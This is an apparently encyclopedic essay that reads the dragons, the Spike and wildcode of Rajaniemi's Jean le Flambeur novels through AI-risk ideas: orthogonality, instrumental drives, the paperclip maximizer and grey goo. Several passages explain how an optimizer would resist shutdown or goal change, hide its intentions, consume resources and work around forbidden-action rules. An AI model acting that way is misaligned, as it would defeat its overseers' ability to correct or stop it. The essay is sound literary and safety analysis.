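# Dragons, the Spike and wildcode: runaway optimizers in Hannu Rajaniemi's fiction

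## The novels, their factions and the AI-risk ideas used to read them

The Jean le Flambeur novels are three science fiction books by the Finnish-born writer Hannu Rajaniemi: *The Quantum Thief* (2010), *The Fractal Prince* (2012) and *The Causal Angel* (2014). They follow a gentleman thief through a Solar System wrecked by technology. An event called the Spike has destroyed Jupiter before the story begins, and wildcode, a mindless rogue nanotechnology, covers the land around the last city on Earth. During the series, dragons, which are powerful artificial intelligences (AIs) with no consciousness or sense of self, eat the Earth. Some readers think the dragons depict what AI-risk researchers fear most, a machine that pursues a goal with great skill and has no other values.

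Rajaniemi, born in 1978, took a doctorate in mathematical physics at Edinburgh. He recalls in Locus' *Hannu Rajaniemi Posthuman Utopias* (2014) that he and a fellow string theorist, Sam Halliday, decided string theory was not for them and founded ThinkTank Maths, which solved industrial mathematics problems for clients such as Motorola and the European Space Agency. He wrote the first novel while working there. He has since co-founded two biotechnology companies, the second of which, Red Queen Bio, works on defences against biological weapons made with the help of AI.

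Rajaniemi sold the trilogy in October 2008 on the basis of twenty-four double-spaced pages, and its ideas are of that time. In *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, the essayist Gwern Branwen places the books in the "pre-deep-learning 2010-era transhumanist zeitgeist". Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on masses of data, began to dominate AI research only in about 2012. The arguments about runaway AI are older, and Branwen thinks the trilogy's ideal reader would already know some of them.

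### A world that copied people first

People in the novels learned to upload human minds (copy them into software) before anyone could build a general artificial intelligence. The blog SelfAwarePatterns opens its review of the trilogy with this point, and most of the setting follows from it. A society that can copy a skilled person a million times and put the copies to work has little need to invent a thinking machine from scratch.

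The books call such a copy a gogol, after Nikolai Gogol, whose novel *Dead Souls* is about a man who buys dead serfs. Gogols run ships, weapons and factories, mostly as slaves. Even simpler software has biological ancestors. In *The Causal Angel (Excerpt)*, Rajaniemi (2014) gives the thief a swarm of search programs "distantly descended from rats and nematode worms". SF Encyclopedia's *Rajaniemi, Hannu* describes a solar system governed by AIs, which is true only if a copied person counts as an AI. According to Branwen, every faction bans whatever might turn into a dragon, and builds with human-like minds or ordinary software instead.

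The first chapter, published as Reactor's *The Quantum Thief (Excerpt)* (2011), shows what an owner can do to a gogol. Jean le Flambeur is in the Dilemma Prison, a virtual jail where millions of copies of him play the prisoner's dilemma against their neighbours with guns. Both players do well if neither shoots and suffer a little if both do, but a player who holds fire while the other shoots does worst, so there is always a reason to shoot. After each round, duplicates of the winner replace the losers in the surrounding cells. The jailers also adjust each prisoner's brain a little between deaths, on the theory that selection will eventually breed cooperators. Rajaniemi told Locus that the idea came from Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, a study of how altruistic strategies can prosper in repeated games. The All-Defector, an inmate that always betrays and appears to each opponent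 as a copy of that opponent, has beaten the scheme.

Mieli, a warrior from the Oort cloud at the edge of the Solar System, breaks one copy of Jean out. Her employer wants something stolen, but Jean must first recover memories that he hid in the Oubliette, a walking city on Mars. In the second book the target is the mind of Matjek Chen, one of the most powerful beings alive, and part of the action moves to Sirr, the last city on Earth. In the third book Jean searches for a captured Mieli while war spreads around him. The Kaminari Jewel, an artifact that can rewrite physical law and that every faction wants, underlies all three plots. Someone uses it at the end, and Branwen describes the result as a separate universe for each of the main powers and, for Jean, a door to somewhere the reader never sees.

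### The Sobornost, the zoku and their war

Jean introduces the Sobornost as "the upload collective that rules the Inner Solar System". Its name is a Russian word for spiritual community, and its members live in guberniyas, planet-sized spheres of matter arranged for computing. The Founders, who created the collective and now exist as vast numbers of copies, are at the top. In the first chapter Reactor published, Jean calls them "god-kings with a trillion subjects" and counts seven faces carved on the prows of their ships. Karan Gill's *Wiki/Glossary for The Quantum Thief / The Fractal Prince / Jean le Flambeur* lists six Founders: Matjek Chen, Joséphine Pellegrini (Mieli's employer), Sumanguru, Vasilev, Hsien-ku and the Engineer of Souls. Each heads a clan of copies, in which later copies respect earlier ones. Everyone else who uploads into the Sobornost works for the clans.

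The Founders justify all this by what they call the Great Common Task. Gill interprets this as uploading every sentient mind in the Solar System, and traces it to Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian philosopher who held that humanity's common duty was to raise the dead through science. Kirkus Reviews' *The Fractal Prince* describes the goal as total control of reality. The two goals are related, because no archive of minds can last forever in a universe that runs down. Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Puzzle Box of a Quest Fantasy* attributes the Kaminari Jewel's appeal to the idea that it would defeat entropy and so end death, "although it's not clear how".

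The zoku are the Sobornost's rivals, a set of societies descended from the clans of online multiplayer games. Rajaniemi arrived at them by asking what a thief could steal in a world where nothing is scarce. His answer, he told Locus, was quantum information, because quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying of an unknown quantum state. The zoku's scarce good is therefore entanglement, a link between quantum systems that lets their holders coordinate in ways no ordinary signal allows. Members carry it in jewels and earn more by serving the group. In the third novel, Jean joins the zoku that manages space traffic, secretly starts a conflict over flight paths, resolves it, and is rewarded with a promotion and more entanglement. He then uses these to have an enemy ship sent by a slower route. The scheme works because, as Jean explains, the members' "jewels force them to follow the zoku volition".

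The Sobornost and the zoku quarrel over copying. The Sobornost will use only technology whose contents it can duplicate and keep forever, and Branwen compares its rejection of quantum devices to religious fervour. Zoku members hold quantum states that nobody can duplicate, so to them the Sobornost's offer of eternal life amounts to dying and being replaced by a replica. Neither side gives individuals much freedom. A gogol belongs to whoever runs it, and the zoku's jewels slowly change a member's wishes to match the group's.

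The two powers fought the Protocol War before the story opens, and the zoku lost. The larger disasters are listed below in order. The first two entries are based on Gill's glossary, the next two on the opening of the third novel, and the last on Branwen's review.

- The Collapse ends ordinary civilization on Earth, and zoku and gogols flee the planet.
- The Spike destroys Jupiter, where many of the zoku live.
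- Dragons eat the Earth, a few days before *The Causal Angel* begins.
- Phobos falls on Mars, "the whole planet ringing like a bell", and Jean's contact there goes silent.
- War engulfs the rest of the Solar System, Saturn and its zoku cities included, until the Jewel ends the universe as its inhabitants knew it.

### Optimizers and their goals

An optimizer is a process that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure and brings it about. A chess program is a small one: it looks through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the best. Decision theory has a general formula for the same procedure:

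a* = argmax_a Σ_o P(o | a) · U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* a possible outcome, P(o | a) the probability of that outcome given the action, and U(o) the outcome's score. For each action, the optimizer multiplies every outcome's score by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Its skill depends on how accurately P predicts outcomes and how broadly it searches, while U defines its goal. The formula doesn't restrict what U may count or require the system to be conscious.

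That separation is the core of the orthogonality thesis. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Two chess computers may differ enormously in strength and still have the same aim, and a highly intelligent system might aim only to count the grains of sand on one beach.

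Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. This is his answer to the common objection that a truly intelligent being would notice how pointless such a life was. He leaves open whether some fuller kind of reason would reject a foolish goal. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a machine could plan very well without grasping them.

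Bostrom himself sets out limits to the thesis. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is possible, not how likely engineers are to build it, though Bostrom adds that a simple goal such as counting grains of sand would be easier to build in than human values.

The argument that optimizers are dangerous depends on instrumental convergence as well as orthogonality. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to seek the same intermediate things. With orthogonality alone, the sand-counter might sit harmlessly on its beach and count. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, protect their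 goals from alteration, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. He points out that most adults fill in a tax return, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do so. They do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of their other goals. His own list is survival, preserving one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For software that can copy itself, he ranks preserving the goal above preserving any particular body, since a copy with the same goal would do the work just as well.

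### From paperclips to all matter

The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, which goes back to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* explains that the example uses paperclips because they are dull and nobody has strong feelings about them, as people might about curing cancer or winning a war.

Suppose an AI of roughly human ability has one goal, to have as many paperclips as possible. At first it collects clips, earns money to buy more and sets up a production line. It also improves its own intelligence, because a more intelligent system would find better ways to make clips. Each improvement lets it find plans that it could not have found before.

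Then the paperclip machine's owners decide that they have enough paperclips. If the machine expects to make a billion more while it runs and none after they switch it off, it will rate any plan that lets them switch it off below one that doesn't. It also has reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, and perhaps to hide its intentions until nobody can, because a version of itself that cared about staplers would make fewer paperclips.

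The maximizer still needs raw material. Steel runs out, but advanced enough technology could make clips, or machines for making clips, from almost anything. Bostrom observes in a footnote that human beings might threaten the project, and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". After the Earth, the maximizer moves on to the other planets. One self-copying probe is enough to start settling other stars, so expansion uses a tiny fraction of the resources it yields. The factories spread outward until the expansion of the universe carries the remaining matter out of reach.

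A more modest goal does not obviously help. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be certain that it counted correctly. If it is 99.9 percent sure, another check might raise that to 99.99 percent, and checking is better than stopping if it sacrifices nothing the agent values. So the agent builds better instruments, and then instruments to test those. A designer could prevent this by giving the agent a reason to stop, such as a penalty for using resources. Competition may also limit it. Bostrom concedes that an agent with rivals of similar power may find the available matter already taken, and that nobody yet understands well how such agents would deal with one another.

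Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a more basic objection to Omohundro, arguing that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the space of moves its makers gave it to search. More computing power would make the program better at chess but could not lead it to seize a power station, because no such move exists for it. This is right about chess programs, and it counts against Omohundro's claim that the drives will appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". The objection is much weaker against a system that plans actions in the physical world, such as the paperclip maximizer, because power stations and people are among the things it can act on.

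## The dragons: AI without values, or a device of plot

Unlike a chess program, which can act only on its board, the dragons in the Jean le Flambeur novels can act on the Earth, and in *The Fractal Prince* they eat it. The books show little of this directly. At the start of *The Causal Angel*, Jean searches recent images of the Earth for Mieli's ship, and the dragons appear in them as "dark gashes in every layer". Readers have to piece together what the dragons are from scattered remarks, and several of the plot facts below come from fans who have done so.

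In his *Wiki/Glossary for The Quantum Thief / The Fractal Prince / Jean le Flambeur*, Gill writes that the Sobornost created the dragons to improve on the human mind. The dragons had no consciousness and no self-loop, the self-referring process that makes a mind a self in the novels. The experiment failed, and the Sobornost had to confine them in virs, virtual worlds like those that uploaded minds live in. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling conventions, the Sobornost then gave up on minds that don't follow the human design and now uses the dragons only as terror weapons. The third novel confirms that the Founder Matjek Chen made the dragons that destroyed the Earth. Jean is looking after a copy of Chen that Chen's parents had made when he was four, and he can't bring himself to tell the boy that his world "was eaten by Dragons that his future self made".

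A program in a vir receives only the inputs its keepers supply and can act only on simulated things, so a confined dragon is in much the same position as the chess program. Confinement fails if the program finds a flaw in the vir or if somebody lets it out. An essay on a reader's blog, *Hannu Rajaniemi's "Quantum Thief" Trilogy* (2015), describes at least three releases. One group of dragons comes out of a fake Kaminari Jewel that the zoku elder Barbicane has booby-trapped, so the Sobornost apparently aren't the only ones who have them. The essay also mentions that Chen's copies carry a caged dragon when serving as observers on Sobornost ships, which would make them very dangerous to capture.

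It is unclear whether dragons copy themselves, though the published opening of *The Causal Angel* has one hint that they might. Jean discovers that someone has corrupted the public records of the Earth's last days, and the best explanation his search programs can find in the chatter of passing ships is that somebody fears "a Dragon infection". That would make sense if a dragon could spread through data, perhaps even through a recording of the dragon. But this is gossip, and Jean immediately thinks of another explanation, that somebody wants to hide Mieli. Gill doesn't mention copying.

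### The missing self-loop

The self-loop comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In the EU-China International Literary Festival interview *Consciousness loops can actually inhabit another person's consciousness*, Rajaniemi traces the stories-within-stories of *The Fractal Prince* partly to the *Arabian Nights* and partly to Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about what he calls strange loops.

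A strange loop appears when a system moves up or down through its own levels and ends where it started. In a print by M. C. Escher, two hands draw each other. The logician Kurt Gödel found a way to give every statement of arithmetic a number, so that a statement about numbers could also be about statements, including itself. Hofstadter thinks something similar happens in a brain. The brain builds symbols for dogs, chairs and other people, and eventually a symbol for the creature it belongs to. This symbol influences what the creature does, which in turn alters the symbol. After some years, the symbol has become an "I" that seems to be in charge.

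Rajaniemi was most interested in the idea that the loop can spread beyond one mind. He told Jewell in *Author Interview* that we build models of the people we deal with and they build models of us, so each person ends up with versions of the others inside them. He reasoned that someone with the right technology could use this to invade and take over another mind. That idea led to the body thieves of *The Fractal Prince*, who enter their victims through stories. A dragon has no self for a story to take hold of, and presumably nobody could persuade one either.

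### The dragon as an optimizer

Gwern Branwen reads the dragons as an AI risk in a footnote to his *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*. He writes that superhuman intelligence is "too possible" in the novels. Anyone who releases the full power of optimization gets a dragon, which sacrifices every human value to power and growth. The outcome has no moral value, and dragons are too dangerous to use except as a last resort, so he compares them to nuclear bombs. He also finds a hint in the books that part of the reason the Sobornost has not conquered the Solar System is that it has to contain its existing dragons. The review's list of links includes Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* where the dragon footnote would fall, so Branwen probably had the theory of AI drives in mind.

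Much of the theory fits. The Sobornost wanted a better mind and got a better problem-solver that cares about nothing people care about, which the orthogonality thesis allows. The dragons eat whatever is around them, as instrumental convergence predicts for a powerful agent with almost any open-ended goal. The Sobornost can copy and edit human minds at will, yet it locked the dragons up instead of repairing them. That would make sense if an optimizer resists changes to its goal, though the Sobornost may not have known how to repair them.

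Another Bostrom paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), comes closer to the novels' vocabulary. It starts where Rajaniemi does, with people who upload their minds and make many copies. Engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Standard modules work together better, so they earn more. An upload might rent a module for arithmetic instead of doing its own, then rent one for language, and finally hire an executive module to make decisions about its life. Some uploads would keep doing these things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, but the others would outcompete them.

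Bostrom doubts that the winners would have to resemble human minds. Human-type minds may be the best design only within the limits of biological brains, and a system that can copy modules and send huge amounts of data between them has different limits. The process could end in a society with advanced technology and great wealth but no conscious being to benefit from it, which he calls "an uninhabited society". He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, and considers this outcome a disaster because nobody in it would be conscious.

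Bostrom calls the conscious agents who keep their hobbies "eudaemonic", from *eudaimonia*, Greek for flourishing. Their mindless competitors take up space, sunlight and matter "like a ravaging fire". The 2015 essay on the trilogy lists *eudaimonia* among the words its author learned from the novels, and explains it as something the dragons lack. The shared term may mean that Rajaniemi had read Bostrom, or only that both had read some Greek philosophy.

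Bostrom's paper also helps explain why the novels' ban on dragons is so fragile. He expects that societies might outlaw the most dangerous kinds of agent, but argues that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could keep evolution under control for long. Any smaller power that held back would lose ground to rivals that didn't. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, similarly argues that AI systems that don't have to respect human life and property may defeat the ones that do, and then recycle human settlements as raw material. The novels have no singleton, and their ban is an understanding between enemies that lasts until Chen breaks it.

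The incentives differ, though. In Bostrom's scenario, outsourcing a skill makes everyone who does it richer, so the practice spreads. A dragon does no useful work for its owner and is valuable only as a threat. The factions therefore lose little by doing without dragons, and Branwen's comparison with nuclear weapons fits better than Bostrom's market. The speed differs too. The Earth in the novels is destroyed quickly, like the worlds in the disasters Bostrom describes as ending "in a bang", which include a self-improving AI with a badly chosen goal. He separates these disasters from the slow loss that is his subject.

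### A way to keep the story human

The other reading starts from a problem that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into early in his career. A novelist can't give a character a cleverer plan than the novelist can think of. Vinge had written "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence, and proposed a sequel in which a human got the same treatment. His editor, John Campbell, turned it down. In Branwen's account, Campbell told him, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

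Vinge later avoided the difficulty by changing the laws of physics. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), superhuman minds can exist only in the galaxy's outer zones, so most of the story takes place further in. Iain M. Banks had another solution in his Culture novels, where, as *Hannu Rajaniemi's "Quantum Thief" Trilogy* points out, the purest artificial minds always leave for a higher plane of existence and cause no trouble.

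The same essay finds two barriers in Rajaniemi's books. The first is the dragons, the monsters that engineers get when they try to build a superintelligence. The second is the Planck locks, which prevent anyone from computing at the smallest scale of physics and so limit how powerful any mind can become. Zinda, a zoku character, suggests that such locks have to exist because without them somebody could predict the future and rewrite the past. The essay argues that the two barriers let Rajaniemi keep events small enough for him and his readers to follow, and build the plot around sympathetic human characters.

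Rajaniemi has reportedly said much the same. According to the blog review that stresses how uploading came before AI in the novels, he once told an interviewer that he didn't necessarily expect AI to turn out like this, but that it was a useful plot device for restricting the story to human-like agents. The blogger doesn't identify the interview. It could be *Sci-Fi Author Hannu Rajaniemi on his Quantum Thief Trilogy* (Danaylov, 2014), a conversation of more than ninety minutes published just after the third novel came out. Danaylov's summary mentions the technological singularity and the importance of "constraints and suffering" for creativity, but not dragons. The remark doesn't appear in the interview that Locus published that year, so for now the only source for it is the blogger's paraphrase.

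Rajaniemi's other comments about the books are consistent with this. He told Locus that he first imagined the prison, then wondered what sort of criminals would be in it, and went back to the gentleman thief Arsène Lupin because he wanted a sympathetic character. He told Jewell that the subjects of the three novels are memory, stories and games. A reviewer at Strange Horizons found an emotional core of *The Fractal Prince* in Tawaddud, a woman from an elite family in Sirr who wants to protect her city and prove herself to the father who has rejected her. Jean barely looks at the dragons even while they are eating the Earth. He notices the dark gashes, thinks "I don't care about them", and zooms in on where Mieli's ship ought to be.

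The dragons may also owe something to fairy tales. Rajaniemi told Jewell that the Schrödinger's box in *The Fractal Prince* reminded him of the *Arabian Nights*, where a jar or a lamp holds a creature that is dangerous to release. He was not talking about dragons, but a dragon in a vir is much the same thing. A fairy tale can end with the lesson that nobody should have opened the jar, but the 2015 essay also raises the question of how anyone could put an unstoppable dragon back once it was out.

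Rajaniemi's praise for Gwern Branwen's review is good evidence that Branwen understood Jean, but very little evidence for the AI-risk reading of the dragons. Rajaniemi said that the review might be his favourite of all time, and that it had caught the trilogy's "emotional core" as well as hidden references he had thought nobody would find. Branwen describes that core as Jean's wish to escape from having to be the same person for ever. The dragons are in a footnote, which begins with the news that Vinge died shortly after Branwen finished the review. Vinge died in March 2024, and Branwen's *‘Sci-Fi’ directory* dates Rajaniemi's comment only to that year, so Rajaniemi may have written it before the footnote took its present form.

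Branwen doesn't choose between the two readings. His footnote is about Vinge's problem, and he presents the dragons as Rajaniemi's solution to it. I think that is right, but the need for a solution explains only why the novels have no superintelligent characters. A law of physics or a religious taboo would have kept them out just as well, so it doesn't explain why Rajaniemi chose a failed experiment that produces intelligence without a self and then devours everything. He had also used a similar creature, cunning and treacherous, in his short story "The Server and the Dragon", which the 2015 essay compares with the trilogy. The main character there is a machine, so the dragon isn't needed to keep the cast human.

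### One forbidden place

Chen's dragons keep to at least one limit, which is the first difficulty for the optimizer reading. Jean admits that he took young Matjek along selfishly, because the boy's jannah, the vir that stored his mind, "was the only place that Chen's Dragons were forbidden to touch". Chen had good reason to spare it, since he needs his childhood self to use the Kaminari Jewel, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books. The 2015 essay mentions another exception, a "Father of Dragons" whom the dragons are programmed to spare. If that is Chen, the two exceptions may be the same one, since the boy in the jannah is also Chen.

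An optimizer can have a limit like this. In the simplest version, its designer removes some actions from the search:

a* = argmax_{a ∉ F} Σ_o P(o | a) · U(o)

Here F is the set of forbidden actions, and the rest of the formula is the same as before. The dragon picks the highest-scoring action that doesn't touch the jannah. If U gave the jannah a high value instead, the dragon would have a reason to guard it, and perhaps to stop Jean from leaving with it. A rule against touching it gives the dragon no such reason, and Jean does get away, in a ship he calls "the jannah ship".

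It is hard to write rules like this that a clever planner can't get around. If a dragon may not touch the jannah but would gain from its destruction, it can look for an action outside F that has the same effect, such as bringing down a nearby mountain. Chen's rule held long enough for Jean to escape. Either Chen wrote it very well or the dragons weren't looking for a way around it, and either would make them less like the uncontrollable optimizers of AI-risk theory.

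Gill and Branwen do not name anything that the dragons are trying to maximize. Branwen mentions power and growth, but these are means to some further end. The missing goal is a smaller problem than it looks, because a paperclip maximizer would look to people nearby much like any other optimizer gathering resources until it started making paperclips.

The paperclip maximizer would not stop at the Earth. In the opening of *The Causal Angel*, refugees crowd the routes out of the inner Solar System, but they are fleeing the Sobornost, which they believe has begun a campaign of forced assimilation. Apart from the rumour of infection, nobody seems to expect the dragons to follow. The 2015 essay also suggests that dragons have no intentions and erase whatever complexity they find, including other dragons. If so, they are more like a fire than a planner. Bostrom's competing agents could spread without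 any grand goal, because the ones that grab resources and multiply are the ones that remain. But that explains the dragons only if they reproduce, and the evidence that they do is gossip.

The dragons' lack of a self-loop raises a separate problem. An agent that protects itself has to represent the fact that switching off a certain machine, itself, would lower its score, which is already a simple form of self-reference. This could be just one entry among many in the agent's model of the world, far short of an "I". But Hofstadter argues in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007) that consciousness necessarily comes with a rich enough set of concepts. On his view, a dragon clever enough to outwit humanity would probably have a self. Rajaniemi took the loop from Hofstadter, but in his fiction an intelligence can exist without one.

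The orthogonality thesis is compatible with both a conscious machine that wants nothing but paperclips and an unconscious one that runs a hospital. Bostrom expects many mindless agents to be harmless or very useful, such as robots that own property and make everyone richer. For him, consciousness determines whether anyone is left to benefit. Because the dragons aren't conscious, no one would be left if they ate the whole Solar System. A conscious dragon with the same appetite would kill just as many people, but it would survive as someone who might be happy.

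## The Spike and wildcode: disasters without a mind behind them

Jupiter is already gone when *The Quantum Thief* opens, and nobody in the novel seems sure what happened to it. According to TV Tropes, the Spike happened only some years earlier, and every faction is still looking for its cause. *Book Review*, written for the shared science fiction setting Orion's Arm, gives this mystery as the reason Mieli breaks Jean out of prison. It calls the Spike "a possible Second Singularity", which turned Jupiter into a black hole or some other strange artifact of space-time. Gill's *Wiki/Glossary for The Quantum Thief / The Fractal Prince* defines it as "a Singularity-level event". Other plot summaries say that somebody used a gravitational singularity as a weapon against the planet.

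Part of the disagreement comes from the word "singularity". In physics it means a point where general relativity predicts infinite density, as at the centre of a black hole. A technological singularity, a term Vinge made popular, is a time when minds more intelligent than ours drive progress so fast that nobody can foresee what comes next. The novels combine the two meanings. Reimer (2020), in *Book Review*, describes pilgrims to Venus, whom the Sobornost collapses into a singularity and uploads, breaking the physical limit on how much information fits in a given space. If a black hole can be part of a computer, the Spike could have been a singularity in both senses.

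The Spike's name may refer to the technological singularity. The Australian writer Damien Broderick called the singularity "the Spike" in a 1997 book of that title, because a graph of ever faster progress ends in a nearly vertical line. Rajaniemi doesn't appear to have said that he took the word from Broderick, and anyone who had seen such a graph could have thought of it.

### What happened at Jupiter

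The first novel's opening chapter, published by Reactor, contains one clue. Mieli's ship, Perhonen, boasts to Jean about its part in the Protocol War and says that "we stole a moon, you know". Mieli had used a strangelet bomb to push Metis, Jupiter's closest moon, out of orbit "just before the Spike". (A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms don't.) This places the Spike in or near a war whose armies moved moons, which makes a weapon a plausible cause, although losing Metis could hardly have destroyed Jupiter, which has tens of billions of times its mass. The third novel has a weapon big enough to do so. According to *Hannu Rajaniemi's "Quantum Thief" Trilogy*, it works by colliding four black holes and has to consume whole planets to fire at full strength.

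At the start of *The Causal Angel*, Isidore Beautrelet, the young detective who has become King of Mars, searches the Martian archives for Jean and finds what looks like a solution. In an excited message, he tells Jean, "It's not just Earth, it's the Spike, and the Collapse", but the message breaks off when Phobos falls. TV Tropes attributes the destruction of Mars to the Great Game Zoku, the zoku's intelligence service. Its agents may have done it to silence Isidore, since Jean had already noticed that somebody was falsifying the records of the Earth's last days.

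The secret probably involves the Kaminari Jewel, which the Kaminari zoku left behind when they vanished. The 2015 essay speculates that they made it during the Spike. In *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, Branwen describes the Jewel as a left-over from "a past Singularity" without saying which. Michael Burnam-Fink's Goodreads review of the third novel, listed under its Finnish title *Kausaalienkeli*, adds that experiments with tiny black holes had shown the deepest rules of the universe to be encrypted, and that the Jewel is the key. So the Kaminari may have opened the Planck locks and left, and the Spike would be what everyone who stayed saw when this happened.

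The end of the trilogy supports that explanation. Mieli uses the Jewel to move the zoku of Supra City, their settlement at Saturn, into another universe. According to TV Tropes, a second Spike consumes Saturn at the same point, and the 2015 essay mentions a second remnant of damaged space-time where the planet used to be. As at Jupiter, a zoku disappears along with a gas giant. The explanation is still an inference. Readers disagree about whether Mieli creates a new universe or changes the old one, and another Goodreads reviewer's list of what the third novel explains includes the cause of the Collapse and the coming of wildcode, but not the cause of the Spike.

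None of these accounts describes the Spike as optimizing anything. It destroyed Jupiter and then stopped, and some of the zoku who had lived there found refuge on Mars. If it was a weapon, whoever fired it did the planning. If the Kaminari caused it, they did the planning because they wanted to leave, and the planet's destruction was a side effect. A superintelligence might conceivably have emerged at Jupiter and gone straight to a universe of its own, with no further use for the planets here, but nobody in the accounts reports meeting one.

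### Living with wildcode

Wildcode is nanotechnology, or molecular-scale machinery, that has escaped control. It has infested the Earth since the Collapse, mixing with the planet's plants, animals and people. Scott Laz (2013), reviewing *The Fractal Prince* for the website Worlds Without End, compares it to a computer virus with a physical form.

Wildcode destroys complicated electronics and other nanotechnology almost at once, according to TV Tropes. That makes the Earth especially dangerous for visitors from space. The body the Sobornost built for Jean has computers in every cell, and he recalls nearly "being eaten by wildcode in Earth's atmosphere". Ordinary human bodies tend to change instead. Reimer mentions a girl with a spider's silk-making organs, people who grow tentacles like a sea anemone's, and skin that turns into jewelled tiles.

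The cheapest way across the desert is by steam train. TV Tropes doesn't explain why the trains survive, but presumably wildcode can't infect a boiler and pistons because they contain no processor or nanomachines. The people of Sirr also have flying carpets made of tiny linked robots. Strange Horizons says these must be free of wildcode and are expensive.

Sirr is made of wreckage, which Kirkus Reviews describes as the remains of a Sobornost spaceship. According to TV Tropes, it was a space station that took so long to fall out of orbit during the Collapse that the people aboard missed the worst of the damage. They now protect themselves from wildcode with Seals, which the ruling Gomelez family makes using Secret Names. Reimer explains that people before the Collapse had filled the Earth's air, rock and water with tiny machines, and that the Names still give access to their abilities. A Seal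 seems to work like an old password that the machines still accept.

The Names belong to the Aun, whom the people of Sirr treat as gods. The Aun taught the Names to an ancestor of the family in exchange for worship and a chance to see the world through human eyes. Anything that can make such a bargain has a mind, and the 2015 essay describes wildcode as both the mind of the Aun and a mass of rogue machines. Gill, however, defines wildcode as "mindless unbound tech". Jean's near-death suggests how both could be partly right. The Aun saved him, so wildcode was attacking him without their help and they were able to interfere. They may live in wildcode as one of many programs running on a computer.

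Uploaded people live in the desert too. The inhabitants of Sirr call them jinn, and some jinn steal bodies by telling stories. In Reimer's account, the story sets off a pattern of activity in the listener's brain that keeps feeding back into itself. Each pass unpacks a little more, as if from a compressed file, until a second mind is running in the same head. Jinn infect people this way deliberately, to get a body. Strange Horizons points out that this also works in the other direction. Tawaddud, the elite family's daughter, tells stories from her own life to jinn to enter their minds and find out what they know.

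### How wildcode protected Sirr

The Sobornost once tried to upload everyone on Earth. According to Gill, the wildcode desert defeated the attempt, which people remember as the Cry of Wrath. Under the agreement that followed, the Sobornost may acquire minds only through the mutalibun, hunters from Sirr. Each hunter has had a bond with a jinn since childhood, which helps them find the stored minds scattered in the desert. In exchange for these minds, the Sobornost gives Sirr scraps of its technology.

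Laz calls wildcode the only thing that saves the people of Sirr. It protects them by accident, and would kill them too if their Seals failed. Their enemies have a thorough plan for humanity and enormous resources, but because of wildcode they still have to buy minds one at a time. Wildcode is mindless and the people of Sirr have learned to live with it, so it is safer for them than a neighbour that has plans for them.

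This couldn't have lasted, because according to TV Tropes the hsien-kus, one of the Founder clans, were building a system to take the Earth apart molecule by molecule and upload the result. The dragons destroyed the Earth first, and wildcode didn't stop them. At the start of *The Causal Angel*, the people, jinn and gods of Sirr, who had resisted being uploaded, survive only as "fractally compressed minds" in the books of a virtual bookshop aboard Jean's ship.

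### Grey goo

Mars has its own pest, the phoboi, self-replicating machines left over from a civil war there. They infest the surface, so the cities have to keep walking to avoid them. As the Oubliette moves, it plants flowers in its footsteps that together act as a telescope pointed at the sky "until the phoboi eat them".

Machines like these have worried people since the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. Drexler imagined a replicator of about a billion atoms. If it could put a million atoms in place every second, it would take 1,000 seconds, or nearly seventeen minutes, to build a copy of itself. Then both machines would build copies, and then all four. Starting with one, the number after *t* seconds is:

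N(t) = 2^(t/1000)

A replicator that doubled every 1,000 seconds would double 36 times in ten hours, producing about 69 billion copies. Within a day the replicators would weigh a ton, and within two days they would weigh more than the Earth. Drexler added that they would run out of raw material long before that in a bottle of chemicals. The danger was a replicator that could live on almost anything, as a hardy bacterium does, and so consume the whole living world. Drexler called this "gray goo", though it need not be gray or gooey.

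Wildcode is much slower. According to TV Tropes, it has had about three centuries to spread, yet the Earth still has a desert, a city and a railway until the dragons come. Laz's comparison with a virus may explain this. A virus can't copy itself out of whatever is nearby, because it needs a living cell. If wildcode likewise needs a machine or a body to infect, then bare rock and steam engines are safe from it.

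Drexler later came to think that nobody needed to build anything like grey goo. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing could use factories fixed in one place, with no loose replicators. Such a factory could make the parts for another factory, so production could still grow very fast. But it could not move about, feed on natural materials or mutate, so an accident could not turn it into grey goo. Somebody would have to design a dangerous replicator deliberately, which would be difficult and have little point. Phoenix and Drexler wanted a ban on building one, but they were more worried about other weapons made with nanotechnology. The phoboi fit this later view quite well, since they came out of a war.

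### Copying and planning

Drexler's formula describes the replicator only by its copying time. Unlike the formula for an optimizer, it has no term for predictions or preferences. Bacteria, for example, have been copying themselves for billions of years without predicting anything.

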